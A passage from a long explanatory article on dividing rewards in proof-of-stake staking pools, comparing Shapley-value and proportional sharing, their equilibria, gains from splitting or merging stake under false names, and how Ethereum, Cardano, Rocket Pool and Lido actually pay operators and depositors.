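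A group of small stakers could also break up the Shapley equilibrium. Their pools hold 42.7 coins each, so members with 32 of those coins could leave together and raise their earnings per coin by a third. Large stakers would then want to enter the new pool, so the change would last only if its members kept them out. Pools in the Shapley equilibrium hold extra coins only because they can't refuse anyone.

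If pools could refuse people, it would matter who made the decision, because members would prefer different pool sizes under Shapley payments. A 16-coin staker who ran a pool would keep admitting small stakers until the small stakers together held 32 coins, long after those already in the pool wanted to stop admitting more.

Under proportional sharing, the remaining members all agree to dismiss anyone the pool doesn't need, because each of them gains. Cao and Yang show that such dismissals also limit how bad an equilibrium can be. Once a pool has dismissed everyone it doesn't need, losing its smallest member would take it below 32 coins, so it has fewer than 64. The stakers left without a pool hold fewer than 32 coins in total, because otherwise they could form one. A network with $w$ winning pools therefore has a total stake of less than $64w + 32$, which is enough for at most $2w$ pools.

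So the giant pool disappears, but nearly half of the possible pools may still be missing. Suppose 32 people have 30 coins each and 64 people have one coin each. They could form 32 full pools, each with one large staker and two small ones. In another equilibrium, the large stakers pair up in 16 pools and the small ones form two, for a total of 18. Each large staker gets half of their pool's reward, and no staker gains by moving alone. Dismissals don't help either, because no small staker would earn more if a large one replaced some of their partners.

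Assuming that every pool uses the same rule also spares the Shapley value from competition with other rules. Suppose some pools paid proportionally and held exactly 32 coins, giving small stakers 1/32 of a reward per coin. A Shapley pool would have to match that rate to attract small stakers. If its large staker had 16 coins, the pool would then hold 22.6 coins of small stake and pay the large staker 29.3% of the reward, compared with 50% in a full proportional pool. A large staker of any size would earn more in the proportional pool.

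## Can a member earn more by splitting stake between several names?

Anyone can hold coins under any number of blockchain addresses, and the other members of a pool can't tell whether two addresses have the same owner. Dividing one stake between several names to collect a larger payment is called a Sybil attack or false-name attack. Proportional sharing prevents members from gaining by splitting their stake within one pool, but not across pools. The Shapley value resists some splits across pools, but an extra name within a pool can change a member's payment a great deal.

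### Several names inside one pool

Proportional sharing pays every coin in a pool the same amount. The 16-coin member of Pool B gets 16/40 of the reward whether the coins are held under one name or sixteen.

A member can earn more by splitting stake because the Shapley value gives a share to each name. In Pool A, [32; 16, 8, 8], all three names are essential, so each gets 1/3 of the reward. If an 8-coin member enters as two names with 4 coins each, all four names are essential and each gets 1/4, so that member's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the member uses $k$ names and the other two members use one each, the member's share is $k/(k+2)$.

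The other members can split their stake too. If each name must hold a whole number of coins, each member of a full pool does best by using one name per coin, whatever the others do. When all members do this, the payments in Pool A become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which are proportional to stake.

If a name can hold arbitrarily little stake, only the cost of creating names limits how many the members create. Suppose each name costs a small fee $c$, measured as a fraction of the reward. When all three members use $k$ names, one more name raises its owner's share of the reward by about $2/(9k)$, so they stop when $kc = 2/9$. Each member still gets 1/3 of the reward but has spent 2/9 of the reward on fees, so the three together waste two thirds of it.

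Splitting can also backfire. The 16-coin member of Pool B, [32; 16, 8, 8, 8], earns 1/2 under one name, and the result of splitting depends on how they divide the coins:

| The 16-coin member of Pool B enters as | Combined Shapley payment |
|---|---|
| one name with 16 | 50% |
| 15 and 1 | 55% |
| 8 and 8 | 40% |
| sixteen names with 1 each | 26.4% |

The 15-and-1 split works because the one-coin name is pivotal whenever exactly the 15-coin name and two 8-coin members arrive before it, since those three together hold 31 coins. Any uneven division into two names gives the same 55%. An 8-coin member of Pool B also gains by entering as two 4-coin names, which raises its share from 1/6 to 1/5.

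Whether splitting earns a member more depends largely on whether the pool needs both names or only one. Suppose three members have 14 coins each and all three are essential, so each gets 1/3 of the reward. If one of them splits into two names with 7 coins each, and the other two members need only one of those names, a name is pivotal only when both names arrive after both of the other members. This happens in 1/6 of the orders, so the member's share falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If the pool needs both names, as in Pool A, a name is pivotal whenever it arrives last, and a member with two names is more likely to have the last arrival than a member with one.

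In their study of false names in voting games, Aziz and colleagues proved that splitting a stake between two names multiplies the member's payment by at least $2/(n+1)$ and at most $2n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of members before the split. Pool A reaches the upper limit, 3/2, and the pool of three 14-coin members reaches the lower limit, 1/2.

The lower limit comes from replacing the undivided member with the two names, side by side, in every order where that member is pivotal. One of the two names must then be pivotal, whichever comes first. Each such order therefore gives two new ones, while the total number of orders grows by a factor of $n+1$, so the two names together earn at least $2/(n+1)$ of what the undivided member earned.

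The upper limit comes from fixing the order of the other members, which leaves $n$ gaps where a name can go. If a name is pivotal in some gap, the undivided member would have been pivotal there too. Of the $n(n+1)$ ways to place the two names, only $2n$ put at least one in that gap, a share of $2/(n+1)$. The undivided member is in that gap with probability $1/n$, so splitting multiplies the member's Shapley value by at most $2n/(n+1)$.

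The limits don't apply to splits into more names. With two members of 31 coins each, one who splits into $k$ names collects only $1/(k+1)$ of the reward, because the other member is pivotal unless they arrive first. The share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 with two names and to 1/32 with 31. (Aziz and colleagues give 2/3 for two names in a smaller pool of this kind, but this overlooks the orders in which both names arrive before the other member.)

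### Finding a split that pays

A split can raise or lower a member's total reward, so a member who wants to cheat has to calculate its effect. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any split raises the reward under the Shapley value is NP-hard, even when the stake is split equally between two names. Rey and Rothe (2018), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, strengthened this result by showing that the problem is PP-complete for any fixed number of names. PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a huge set of candidates pass an easy test. A fast method for PP would also solve every problem in NP and many that are probably harder.

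PP fits because a member deciding whether to split must compare the number of orders in which the names are pivotal with the number in which the undivided member is. Rey and Rothe's proof for the reverse problem, whether two members gain by merging, also compares two counts. In the pools they construct, two members with one coin each gain by merging exactly when more groups of the other members fall two coins short of the threshold than one coin short. If the number of names is not fixed in advance, the splitting problem is at least as hard as PP, and its exact difficulty is open.

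Kiayias and colleagues suggest that this difficulty could deter manipulators. But the difficulty gives a small stake pool little protection, because the hard cases involve stakes with many digits. A member with 16 whole coins has only eight ways to divide them between two names and can compute the payments for each with a table of groups.

Aziz and colleagues tested this search on random voting games with 5 to 24 players, whose weights averaged 200. The threshold in each game fell anywhere between zero and the total weight. They tried every division of a player's weight into two whole numbers. In over 95.5% of the games, at least one division increased the player's payment, although fewer than 40% of all divisions did. A pool that is nearly full is easier to exploit than these games, because any split increases a member's payment if every member is essential and each new name holds more than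 the surplus.

### When several large members split

In the false-name game of Gafni and colleagues, each large member chooses how to divide their stake among names in whole units and collects the payments to all those names. Their example has three members with 8 coins each and eight with one coin each, which exactly fills a 32-coin pool, so each of the eleven gets 1/11 of the reward, or 9%. If two of the large members divide their stakes into single coins, the third gets only 1/25. If the third does the same, each of the three gets 1/4. The one-coin members can't divide their stakes, and their combined share falls from 8/11 to 1/4.

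The large members together never get more than twice their proportional share, however they split their stake between names. This follows from the cap that Gafni and colleagues proved for pools without false names, because the names can be treated as the members of another pool.

By dividing the stake into single coins, a single large staker among one-coin members can also guarantee at least half of what the best possible split would pay. Every name is then equal, so the staker gets the proportional share. This raises the share of a 16-coin staker in a full pool with 16 one-coin members from 1/17 to 1/2, but lowers the share of a 31-coin staker among 31 one-coin members from 31/32 to 1/2. The guarantee fails if the other members hold more than one coin each. In Pool B, the single-coin split pays 26.4%, less than half of the 55% from the uneven split.

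### Merging

Members can also combine their stakes under one name, which leaves their total payment unchanged under proportional sharing. Under the Shapley value, merging two 8-coin members of Pool A would cut their combined payment from 2/3 to 1/2. In Pool B the same merger raises their combined payment from 1/3 to 1/2 and leaves the remaining 8-coin member with nothing, because the two 16-coin names now reach the threshold on their own. Small members of Pool B can therefore gain either by splitting or by merging.

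Members who merge need trust or a smart contract to divide what the joint name receives, but a member who buys out another does not. Aziz and colleagues prove that under the Shapley value, a member always receives at least as much after buying out a larger member as after buying out a smaller one. The Banzhaf index doesn't guarantee this. With stakes of 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 coins and a threshold of 9, a 3-coin member's index rises to 0.412 after buying out the 2-coin member but only to 0.400 after buying out the other 3-coin member.

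### Proportional sharing invites splitting across pools

Suppose one pool has two members with 17 coins each, and another has one member with 17 coins and fifteen with one coin. The threshold is 32, so the first pool has two spare coins and the second has none. This is the best equilibrium under proportional sharing, so nobody gains by moving their whole stake. But Kiayias and colleagues point out that a member of the first pool gains by moving a single coin to the second. Both pools then have 33 coins, and the payment rises from 1/2 to

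$$\frac{16}{33} + \frac{1}{33} = \frac{17}{33}.$$

Moving two coins is better still, at 15/32 + 2/34, or 52.8%. A third coin would take the first pool below the threshold.

The gain arises because a large staker's coins dilute one another. The 17-coin member holds half of the first pool, so half of the dilution from adding a coin there falls on their own earlier coins. In a pool where they have no other coins, it falls entirely on other people.

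To find the best split, the staker first leaves enough coins in the old pool to keep it at the threshold. This always pays, since coins in a pool of exactly 32 earn 1/32 each, and coins added to any other winning pool earn less. The staker then places the remaining coins one at a time, each where it adds the most. If the others in a pool hold $m$ coins and the staker already has $s$ there, the next coin adds

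$$\frac{m}{(m+s)(m+s+1)}.$$

This amount shrinks with every coin added, so placing each coin greedily gives the best total.

Kiayias and colleagues describe a slightly different method, in which the staker always adds to the pool with the lowest total. This works when the other members hold the same amount in every pool, but not in general. If a staker has 8 coins to place in pools of 32 and 40, this method puts all 8 in the smaller pool and earns 20.0% of a reward. Putting 6 in the smaller pool and 2 in the larger one earns 20.6%.

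A pool's surplus limits how much a member can gain by splitting. If every pool holds exactly 32 coins, nobody can withdraw a coin without making the old pool fail, so splitting never earns more. In a network with 1,000 pools and 20 spare coins spread evenly among them, a 16-coin staker could move 0.02 coins and would gain about 0.03% of a reward. Larger gains require pools like the one with two 17-coin members, where the large stakes don't add up to exactly the threshold and there are too few small stakes to make up the difference.

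### The Shapley equilibrium resists one kind of split

In the Shapley value's equilibrium with an ocean of small stakers, each large staker shares a pool with small stakers only, and the remaining small stakers form pools of 42.7 coins. Kiayias and colleagues prove that no large staker can gain by dividing their stake between several of these pools, and they count this as an advantage of the Shapley value.

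A staker with $a$ coins in a pool with $k$ coins of small stake gets $(k+a-h)/k$ of the reward, so it loses $1/k$ of the reward for each coin it withdraws. For a 16-coin staker, $k$ is 26.1 and the loss is 3.8% per coin. In a pool of small stakers, a withdrawn coin would earn only 1/42.7, or 2.3%. Kiayias and colleagues show that a name in another large staker's pool also earns no more than $1/k$ per coin. Since no coin can earn more elsewhere than the staker loses by withdrawing it, the staker keeps all its coins in one place.

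The proof does not cover the case where the staker withdraws more than the pool's surplus, here 10.1 coins. The old pool then fails, so the staker loses nothing more by withdrawing further coins. The theorem still holds, because a staker who abandons the old pool does no better by spreading the coins than by moving them all to one pool, and in equilibrium that move brings no gain.

The result depends on the equilibrium. Kiayias and colleagues give an example outside equilibrium, with two large stakers in one pool and small stakers holding 32 coins in total in another. If the large stakers have 17 coins each, one of them can leave 16 in the first pool, still get half of that pool's reward, and move the remaining coin to the second pool to earn about 1/32 of its reward.

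Stakers with more than the threshold could also take part under several names. Kiayias and colleagues show that they gain nothing by dividing their stake into equal parts smaller than the threshold. Someone with 64 coins earns two rewards by running two validators alone, but would earn only 1.55 by putting 16 coins under a different name in each of four equilibrium pools.

### Two names in the same pool

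This theorem assumes that a staker can split stake across several pools but can't use more than one name in the same pool. Nothing on a blockchain enforces this limit, and without it the Shapley equilibrium is easy to exploit.

The formula for two large stakers gives the payments. If the 16-coin staker enters the equilibrium pool as two 8-coin names, the ocean still has 26.1 coins and each name gets

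$$\frac{(32-8)^2 - (32-16)^2 + (26.1+8-32)^2}{2 \times 26.1^2} \approx 23.8\%.$$

Together the names get 47.5%, compared with 38.8% under one name. An uneven split into 10.1 and 5.9 coins pays 48.9%. The next table shows the effect of splitting for stakers of other sizes, each in their own equilibrium pool.

| Large staker's stake | One name | Two equal names | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
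| 10 | 28.2% | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 38.8% | 47.5% | 38.0% |
| 21.3 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 24 | 56.7% | 81.3% | 56.5% |
| 30 | 78.3% | 95.3% | 76.5% |

A 10-coin staker loses a little with two equal names but gains with unequal ones, getting 30.3% by entering as 8.6 and 1.4.

These gains come at the expense of the small stakers, who can leave. When the 16-coin staker enters as two names, each small coin in the pool earns 2.0% instead of 2.3%. Small stakers then move to other pools until the rates are equal again, which happens when 22.2 of their coins remain. The 16-coin staker still gets 48.0%, so the gain lasts. In the earlier examples of large stakers joining other pools, the gain disappeared once the small stakers reacted.

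The Shapley value's advantage over proportional sharing holds only if a pool can stop one person from joining under more than one name. This condition is a serious limit on the theorem, because a protocol that could link names to people would also have other ways to prevent splitting.

### Paying by squares or square roots

Rules that pay in proportion to a power of the stake can also be exploited, though in different situations. Inside a pool, paying by squares discourages splitting but rewards merging, because the square of a stake is larger than the sum of the squares of its parts. In Pool A, this rule pays 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the two 8-coin members could raise their combined share from 1/3 to 1/2 by merging.

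Sharing the reward in proportion to squared stakes can also make it profitable to split stake across pools. A staker with 24 coins in a pool with thirty-two one-coin members already gets 94.7% of the reward, so they would gain little from adding coins there. If they instead put 12 coins into each of two such pools, they would get 81.8% of the reward in each. The rule's price of stability is also unbounded.

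Paying members in proportion to the square root of their stake has a price of stability of at most 2 in the networks Kiayias and colleagues study, but it rewards splitting everywhere. In one of its equilibria, stakers with 16 coins each share a pool with 29 one-coin members, and the other small stakers form pools of 32 or 33. The square root of 16 is 4, so a large staker gets 4/33, or 12.1%, of a pool's reward. If one of them instead sends one coin to each of sixteen other large stakers' pools, each coin earns 1/34 of a pool's reward, for a total of 47.1%. Splitting into sixteen one-coin names within the original pool would earn 35.6%. Once everyone holds one-coin names, the rule pays in proportion to stake.

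### Why no rule stops every split

Kiayias and colleagues give a general reason to expect failures like these. Suppose a rule ignores members' names, and doubling a member's stake less than doubles their payment when the other members' stakes stay the same. If two pools have the same stakes from other members, the member earns more by putting half their stake in each than by putting it all in one. Under proportional sharing, a staker who adds 16 coins to a pool with 32 coins of small stake gets 1/3 of the reward. Adding 8 coins to each of two such pools pays 1/5 of the reward twice, or 2/5 in total.

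Xi Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that proportional sharing is the only rule that ignores members' names, pays out the whole reward and prevents both splitting and merging inside a pool. Under proportional sharing, a member can sometimes earn more by splitting stake across pools, so no rule with those properties also prevents this.

A similar conflict arises with penalties in restaking, where people pledge coins they have already staked on a blockchain to secure other services for extra rewards. If they attack a service, they lose some of that stake. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) distinguishes two ways to reduce the loss. An attacker with 200 ETH who needs only 100 for an attack can keep the other 100 safe under a second name. The attacker can also use several names in the attack, which reduces the loss if their penalties add up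 to less than the penalty for one name.

A penalty based on how much of each attacker's stake the attack needed prevents the first trick but not the second. In one example, an attacker with a stake of 1.5 loses 1.33 under one name and 0.99 under three. Taking the same fraction of every attacker's stake prevents the second trick, but the first can still benefit an attacker when an attack covers several services.

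Chitra and colleagues prove that no penalty rule meeting three mild conditions can remove both incentives in every case. The conditions are that splitting a stake between names that behave identically must not change the total penalty, the penalty must leave too little attacking stake to exceed the threshold, and nobody can lose more than their stake. They also find that splitting lowers the chance of a successful attack when operators and services are linked at random with equal probability, but can raise it when some services are easier to attack than others. These results concern penalties rather than shares of a reward, but proportional sharing has a similar difficulty. A rule that treats every coin alike removes the gain from using extra names in one place, but people can still gain by choosing where to put each part of their stake.

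## What changes when the reward is not all or nothing?

Until May 2025, an Ethereum validator earned the same with 40 ETH as with 32. The Pectra upgrade then raised the maximum stake that can earn rewards from 32 to 2,048 ETH per validator, according to The Block's *Lido begins consolidating $16 billion worth of staked ETH*. A validator still earns nothing below 32 ETH, but every coin above that minimum, up to the new maximum, now earns at the same rate as the first 32.

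### What the protocols pay

Ethereum's *EIP-7251*, which specifies the change, keeps the minimum stake for a validator at 32 ETH to encourage people to run validators alone. Lido's current modules still start each validator with a 32 ETH deposit.

The old rule was even stricter than the all-or-nothing model. According to *EIP-7251 FAQ*, the protocol treated any balance above 32 ETH as inactive and sent it back to the owner, so Pool B's 8 spare coins would not have stayed in the validator. Owners have to convert a validator before it can earn on more than 32 ETH, and many have not. Lido reports that in mid-2026 converted validators held about 32% of all staked ETH, and that its conversions would raise this to 52%. The all-or-nothing model therefore still fits a large part of the network.

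The change also gives some people less reason to pool. Someone with 40 ETH no longer needs partners for the last 8, because one validator can earn rewards on all 40.

When Algorand began paying block producers in January 2025, an account needed at least 30,000 ALGO, the network's coin, to qualify, and a qualifying account could expect rewards in proportion to its balance. On Cardano, a pool's reward grows with its stake up to a saturation point, beyond which extra coins add nothing.

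### A sum of threshold rewards

Let one unit of reward be what one coin earns in a working validator. A group with 32 coins is then worth 32, Pool B with its 40 coins is worth 40, and a group with 31 is worth nothing. This is the same as a prize of 32 for reaching 32 coins, plus a prize of 1 for reaching 33, another for reaching 34, and so on. Each prize is a threshold reward, and additivity allows a pool to divide the prizes separately and add up the results. If $\phi_i^{(q)}$ is member $i$'s Shapley payment when the threshold is $q$, and the pool has $M$ coins in total (at most 2,048), then

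$$\phi_i = 32\,\phi_i^{(32)} + \phi_i^{(33)} + \phi_i^{(34)} + \dots + \phi_i^{(M)}.$$

In Pool B, the 16-coin member gets 1/2 of the large prize and each of the others gets 1/6. The pool needs all four members to reach any total from 33 to 40 coins, so they split the eight small prizes equally. The 16-coin member therefore gets $32/2 + 8/4 = 18$ and each 8-coin member gets $32/6 + 8/4 = 7\tfrac13$, which are 45% and 18.3% of the total reward of 40.

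| Pool | Shapley, all-or-nothing reward | Shapley, every coin above 32 earns too | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 16, 8, 8 | 33.3%, and 33.3% each | 33.3%, and 33.3% each | 50%, and 25% each |
| B: 16, 8, 8, 8 | 50%, and 16.7% each | 45%, and 18.3% each | 40%, and 20% each |
| C: 16, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40%, and 15% each | 36.7%, and 15.8% each | 33.3%, and 16.7% each |

Pool A has no coins beyond the threshold, so its payments stay the same. In the other two pools, the new payments lie between the old Shapley payments and the proportional ones.

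The gap closes as pools grow. Suppose a staker with $a$ coins joins an ocean of $k$ coins, where $k$ is at least 32. If the staker arrives when between $32-a$ and 32 coins are in the pool, the staker is credited with the whole total at that moment. A staker who arrives later adds only $a$. The average comes to

$$a + \frac{a^2}{2k},$$

where the first term is exactly the proportional payment. In a validator with the full 2,048 coins, a 16-coin member would get just 0.4% more than under proportional sharing.

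### Proportional sharing loses its main faults

Under proportional sharing, a newcomer's spare coins no longer reduce what the other members earn, because those coins earn rewards of their own. Each member earns one unit per coin in any pool holding between 32 and 2,048 coins.

Two of the earlier objections to proportional sharing disappear as a result. No group can earn more than one unit per coin by leaving, and its members already get that much, so the division is always in the core. A member also gains nothing by splitting a stake across pools, because splitting helped only when it reduced dilution.

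The Shapley value improves less. In Pool B, the 16-coin member and two 8-coin members together receive 32⅔ and could earn only 32 on their own, so they no longer gain by leaving. But in Pool C, the four 8-coin members together receive 30.4 and could earn 32 without the 16-coin member. Members of Pool A can also still gain by using extra names, because that pool has no spare coins and so works as before.

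Moves between pools can do more lasting damage than they do with an all-or-nothing reward. In the example of six people with 24, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 8 coins, the Shapley value gives the 24-coin staker 16 units in a pair with one 8-coin staker, 28.8 after leaving to join the other four, and still 28 after the abandoned partner follows. With an all-or-nothing reward, the staker lost the gain once the partner followed.

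The single pool that results earns as much in total as the two pools did, so the cost to the members is smaller than before. The number of validators falls, but it has become a poor measure of decentralisation. The specification describes many Ethereum validators as "redundant" because the same owner runs several of them under separate keys. Lido expects its conversions to cut the network from about 880,000 validators to about 628,000, with the same operators in charge. A measure like the one Kiayias and colleagues use, which counts winning pools, would have to count independent operators instead.

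### Pools with several validators

A pool that has not converted its validators earns one full reward for every 32 coins and nothing for the remainder. Because the Shapley value is additive, a member's share is the sum of their shares for separate thresholds at 32, 64, 96 coins and so on, each worth one reward.

Suppose a pool has one 16-coin member and six 8-coin members, for a total of 64 coins, and runs two validators. The 16-coin member's share of the first reward is 2/7, by the formula for one large staker. The second reward requires all seven members, so each gets 1/7 of it. In total, the 16-coin member gets 3/7 of one reward, or 0.43, compared with 0.5 under proportional sharing. If another 8-coin member joins, the 16-coin member gets 1/4 of each reward, or 0.5 in total, compared with 0.44 under proportional sharing.

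These swings get smaller as the number of validators grows. In a pool of 320 coins with one 16-coin member and thirty-eight 8-coin members, the 16-coin member gets 0.49 of a reward, close to its proportional share of 0.5. A member's Shapley value averaged over all thresholds is exactly proportional to its stake, and a pool with many validators comes close to averaging over all thresholds.

The Shapley payments also depend on how the pool divides its coins among validators. If the 64-coin pool merges its two validators into one, its total reward and the proportional payments stay the same, but the 16-coin member's Shapley payment rises from 0.43 to 0.54 of a reward. This happens because a group of 40 coins used to earn one reward and now earns one and a quarter, which changes how much each member adds by joining. An operator using the Shapley rule could therefore shift income between members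 by making a decision that looks purely technical.

### Rewards that rise up to a cap

When a reward grows with each coin up to a cap, as Cardano's does, the thresholds run from 1 to the cap. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* proves that adding up the voting-game payments for these thresholds gives the random arrival rule for dividing an estate. Under this rule, members arrive in a random order and collect one unit per coin until the total reaches the cap.

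If Pool B had a cap of 32 and no minimum, the 16-coin member would collect 16 units in every position except the last, where only 8 would be left. Its average would be 14 units, or 43.8% of the reward, and each 8-coin member would get 6, or 18.8%.

The proof uses two games that are duals of each other. In the bankruptcy game, a group is worth what remains of the estate after everyone outside the group has been paid in full. In the pool, a group is worth its own coins up to the cap. The Shapley value is the same in both games. It is always in the core of the bankruptcy game, so no group there can do better on its own, but every member of the capped Pool B would earn more in a pool with room under its cap. The 16-coin member could get 16 there instead of 14.

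When the pool's total stake is below the cap, each member adds one unit of reward per coin, so the Shapley value and proportional sharing agree. They also agree when the total stake is exactly twice the cap, whatever the individual stakes. In that case, the amounts a member adds in any joining order and in its reverse sum to that member's stake, so every member averages half a unit per coin.

The theorem gives a shortcut for Ethereum as well. If every threshold from 1 upwards paid one unit, each member would simply earn $a_i$, their own stake. Ethereum pays nothing at the thresholds from 1 to 31 and pays 32 at once at the 32nd. If $R_i$ is what the random arrival rule would give member $i$ from an estate of 32, then

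$$\phi_i = a_i + 32\,\phi_i^{(32)} - R_i.$$

For the 16-coin member of Pool B, this is $16 + 16 - 14 = 18$, as before. Computing the payments for a pool with 2,000 coins therefore requires only the thresholds from 1 to 32.

#### Running costs

A fixed cost creates a threshold even if the protocol doesn't set one. Suppose running the machine costs 8 units and each coin earns one unit. A group then receives its earnings minus 8, or nothing if it earns less than 8. The same paper illustrates this kind of game with people who organise an event together and have to pay for the venue, and it shows that the game is a bankruptcy game in another form.

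With Pool B's stakes and no minimum, the first member to arrive bears the cost, since even 8 coins are enough to cover it. The four members are equally likely to arrive first, so the Shapley value charges each of them 2 units. Proportional sharing charges the 16-coin member 3.2 units and the others 1.6 each. Under either rule, no group gains by leaving.

Extra names have the opposite effect to the one they have with a threshold. If the 16-coin member entered as two 8-coin names, the two would together pay two fifths of the bill, or 3.2 units. A large staker would rather use one name, and two small stakers would gain by merging.

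### Cardano pays pools by one rule and members by another

Ethereum's protocol pays only the pool, and services such as Lido divide the reward among the members through their own contracts. Cardano's protocol itself divides the reward among the members. *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024) reports that Cardano has used the scheme in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* since July 2020.

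The scheme starts from a target number of pools, $k$. A pool saturates when it holds $1/k$ of the total stake, and members of a saturated pool have a reason to move, because additional coins dilute their earnings. A second parameter, $\alpha$, adds a bonus that grows with the operator's own stake in the pool. At saturation, the reward is proportional to

$$\text{pool's stake} + \alpha \times \text{operator's stake}.$$

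The operator first recovers the declared running cost, then takes a margin, which is a percentage of the remainder. All members, including the operator, share what is left in proportion to their stakes.

The designers prove that this game has an equilibrium with exactly $k$ pools of equal size, run by the people with the best combination of low costs and large stakes. Operators have no reason to lie about their costs. The bonus makes it expensive to run many pools under different names, because an operator has to put stake behind each one.

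The result needs a different notion of equilibrium from the one Kiayias and colleagues use. If members have already chosen their pools and don't react, every operator does best by raising the margin to 100%. The designers therefore assume that members judge a pool by what it will pay once it is full.

The scheme does not depend on a proportional split inside the pool, but the bonus would make a Shapley split differ from a proportional one. The bonus requires both the operator's stake and the members' coins, and the scheme's formula makes it grow linearly with the members' coins. If the operator holds a tenth of a saturated pool and many tiny stakers hold the rest, the Shapley value gives the operator about half of the bonus, while proportional sharing gives a tenth of it, plus any income from the margin.

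### How Rocket Pool and Lido pay

The large Ethereum services follow the same general pattern as Cardano. The operator takes a commission, and the depositors share the rest in proportion to their coins.

Since an upgrade in February 2026, Rocket Pool has matched an operator's 4 ETH with 28 from depositors, according to The Defiant's *Why Now Is the Best Time to Stake ETH on Rocket Pool*. According to Rocket Pool's *The Saturn 1 Upgrade*, the operator gets 5% of the earnings on the depositors' 28 ETH, operators who have staked Rocket Pool's own token, RPL, share 9%, and the depositors keep 86%. If each ETH earns 1 unit, an operator with no RPL earns 4 units on their own ETH and 1.4 in commission, which is 16.9% of the validator's earnings for 12.5% of its stake. Rocket Pool plans to lower the amount an operator must put up to 1.5 ETH per validator from their third validator onward.

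Lido takes a fee of 10% of rewards and passes 90% to depositors. Its operators get part of the fee, and their own coins serve as a bond on top of the 32 that depositors supply. The terms of its open module, which anyone can join, appear in Lido's *Community Staking Module Overview*:

| Type of operator | Bond for the first validator | Bond for each later one | Operator's share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
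| Default | 2.4 ETH | 1.3 ETH | 3.5% |
| Verified independent staker | 1.5 ETH | 1.3 ETH | 6% on the first 16, then 3.5% |
| Cluster of four verified stakers | 1.5 ETH | 0.5 ETH | 3.5% on the first 64, then 2% |
| Default, for validators of up to 2,048 ETH | 32 ETH | 30 ETH | 2% |

Lido invests the bond in its own pool, so the bond earns the same 90% as any other deposit. A default operator with one validator earns 2.16 units on the bond and 1.12 in commission, or 1.37 units per coin. Rocket Pool's operator earns 1.35 per coin. A cluster of four earns 3.1 per coin on a later validator, but its members have to share it.

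Neither service uses the Shapley value, and no deployed staking pool is known to use it. According to Kiayias and colleagues, pools typically take a commission and then split the rest proportionally, both in protocols with built-in pooling and on outside platforms. A small group could adopt the Shapley value with existing tools. Lido lets an operator send fixed percentages of its income to as many as ten addresses, and the group could set those percentages to its Shapley shares. It would have to update them whenever someone joined or left. For a cluster of four people with identical roles, both rules give each person a quarter.

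### What a commission pays for

The Shapley value pays people more when the pool can't do without them, and a commission does something similar for the operator. Coins are interchangeable, but somebody has to run the machine. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider (2022), in *Staking Pools on Blockchains*, point out that all members of a mining pool bear costs, whereas in a stake pool only the operator does. Under a purely proportional split, the operator would earn the same per coin as everyone else but would have to cover those costs alone.

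The Shapley value can account for the operator's role if the game includes it. Suppose one of the 8-coin members of Pool B is the only one who can run the validator, and every coin above 32 earns. To earn anything, the pool needs that member, the 16-coin member and at least one of the other two. The operator's share rises from 18.3% to 38.3%. A proportional pool would have to pay the operator a 23% commission on the others' earnings to give the same share.

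Actual commissions are far lower because operators can be replaced. If the 16-coin member of Pool B could also run the machine, the operator's premium would vanish, since every group with enough coins already includes that member. The premium depends on which pool members have the skill, but real commissions are set by competition from outsiders who would do the job. Lido's *Curated Module Fee Changes*, a proposal that Lido's voters approved, cites competition as a reason for changing its professional operators' pay, because some operators elsewhere were offering to run validators for 1–3% of the rewards.

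The Shapley value also depends on whom the pool counts as a member. The Rocket Pool validator is exactly full, so all members get equal shares under the Shapley value. If the pool counts the depositors' contract as one member, the operator, who put in 4 coins, gets half of the reward. If it counts 280 depositors with a tenth of a coin each, the operator gets 1/281. The operator's actual share is 16.9%, which lies between the two, and Rocket Pool's members can vote to change it when the market changes.

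Leaving commissions to the market also carries a risk. Gersbach and colleagues model a network in which some operators want to disrupt the blockchain and don't care about income. If operators can set their own terms, these malicious operators attract most of the depositors by giving away nearly all their earnings. A fixed commission prevents them from competing this way. The same danger would arise under any sharing rule that operators choose freely, including a Shapley rule with unusually generous terms for small members.

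### Bonds and penalties

Coins in pools with a bond don't all run the same risk, so equal risk can't justify paying them equally. When a Lido validator loses money through its operator's fault, for example because it signed contradictory messages and the protocol destroyed part of its stake, Lido takes the loss out of the operator's bond first. If the bond is too small, Lido records the difference as a debt and collects it from the operator's later rewards.

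If staked coins earn 3% a year, a Rocket Pool operator's commission of 1.4 units is worth about 0.042 ETH a year. If the validator loses 1 ETH through the operator's fault and the bond covers all of it, the operator pays 0.875 ETH more than under a proportional split of the loss. Earning that difference back takes about 21 years of commission, before the cost of the machine and the operator's time.

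The Shapley value would not replace the bond. It divides a loss in the same way as a gain, so if a penalty grows in proportion to the validator's balance, the 16-coin member of Pool B bears 45% of it and each 8-coin member 18.3%. The 16-coin member would pay the most even if one of the others had run the machine badly. Proportional sharing has the same fault to a lesser degree, since the 16-coin member would bear 40% and each 8-coin member 20%. Making the careless member pay requires a rule based on conduct, which can't be determined from stakes or pivotal positions.

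A bond also limits who can be an operator, which gives operators some of the scarcity that the Shapley value rewards. The 28 coins of Rocket Pool's depositors can't become a validator until someone adds 4 coins of their own and is willing to lose them. A lower bond lets more people become operators and lets each of them run more validators, but it leaves less money to cover a loss. Lido has recently started requiring bonds from its professional operators, who run about 90% of its pooled stake. It used to rely on their reputation and their promise to cover any losses. Under the terms in Lido's *Curated Module v2 Overview*, most types of operator post 11 ETH for the first validator, 0.1 ETH for each of the next 17 and 0.7 ETH for each one after that.
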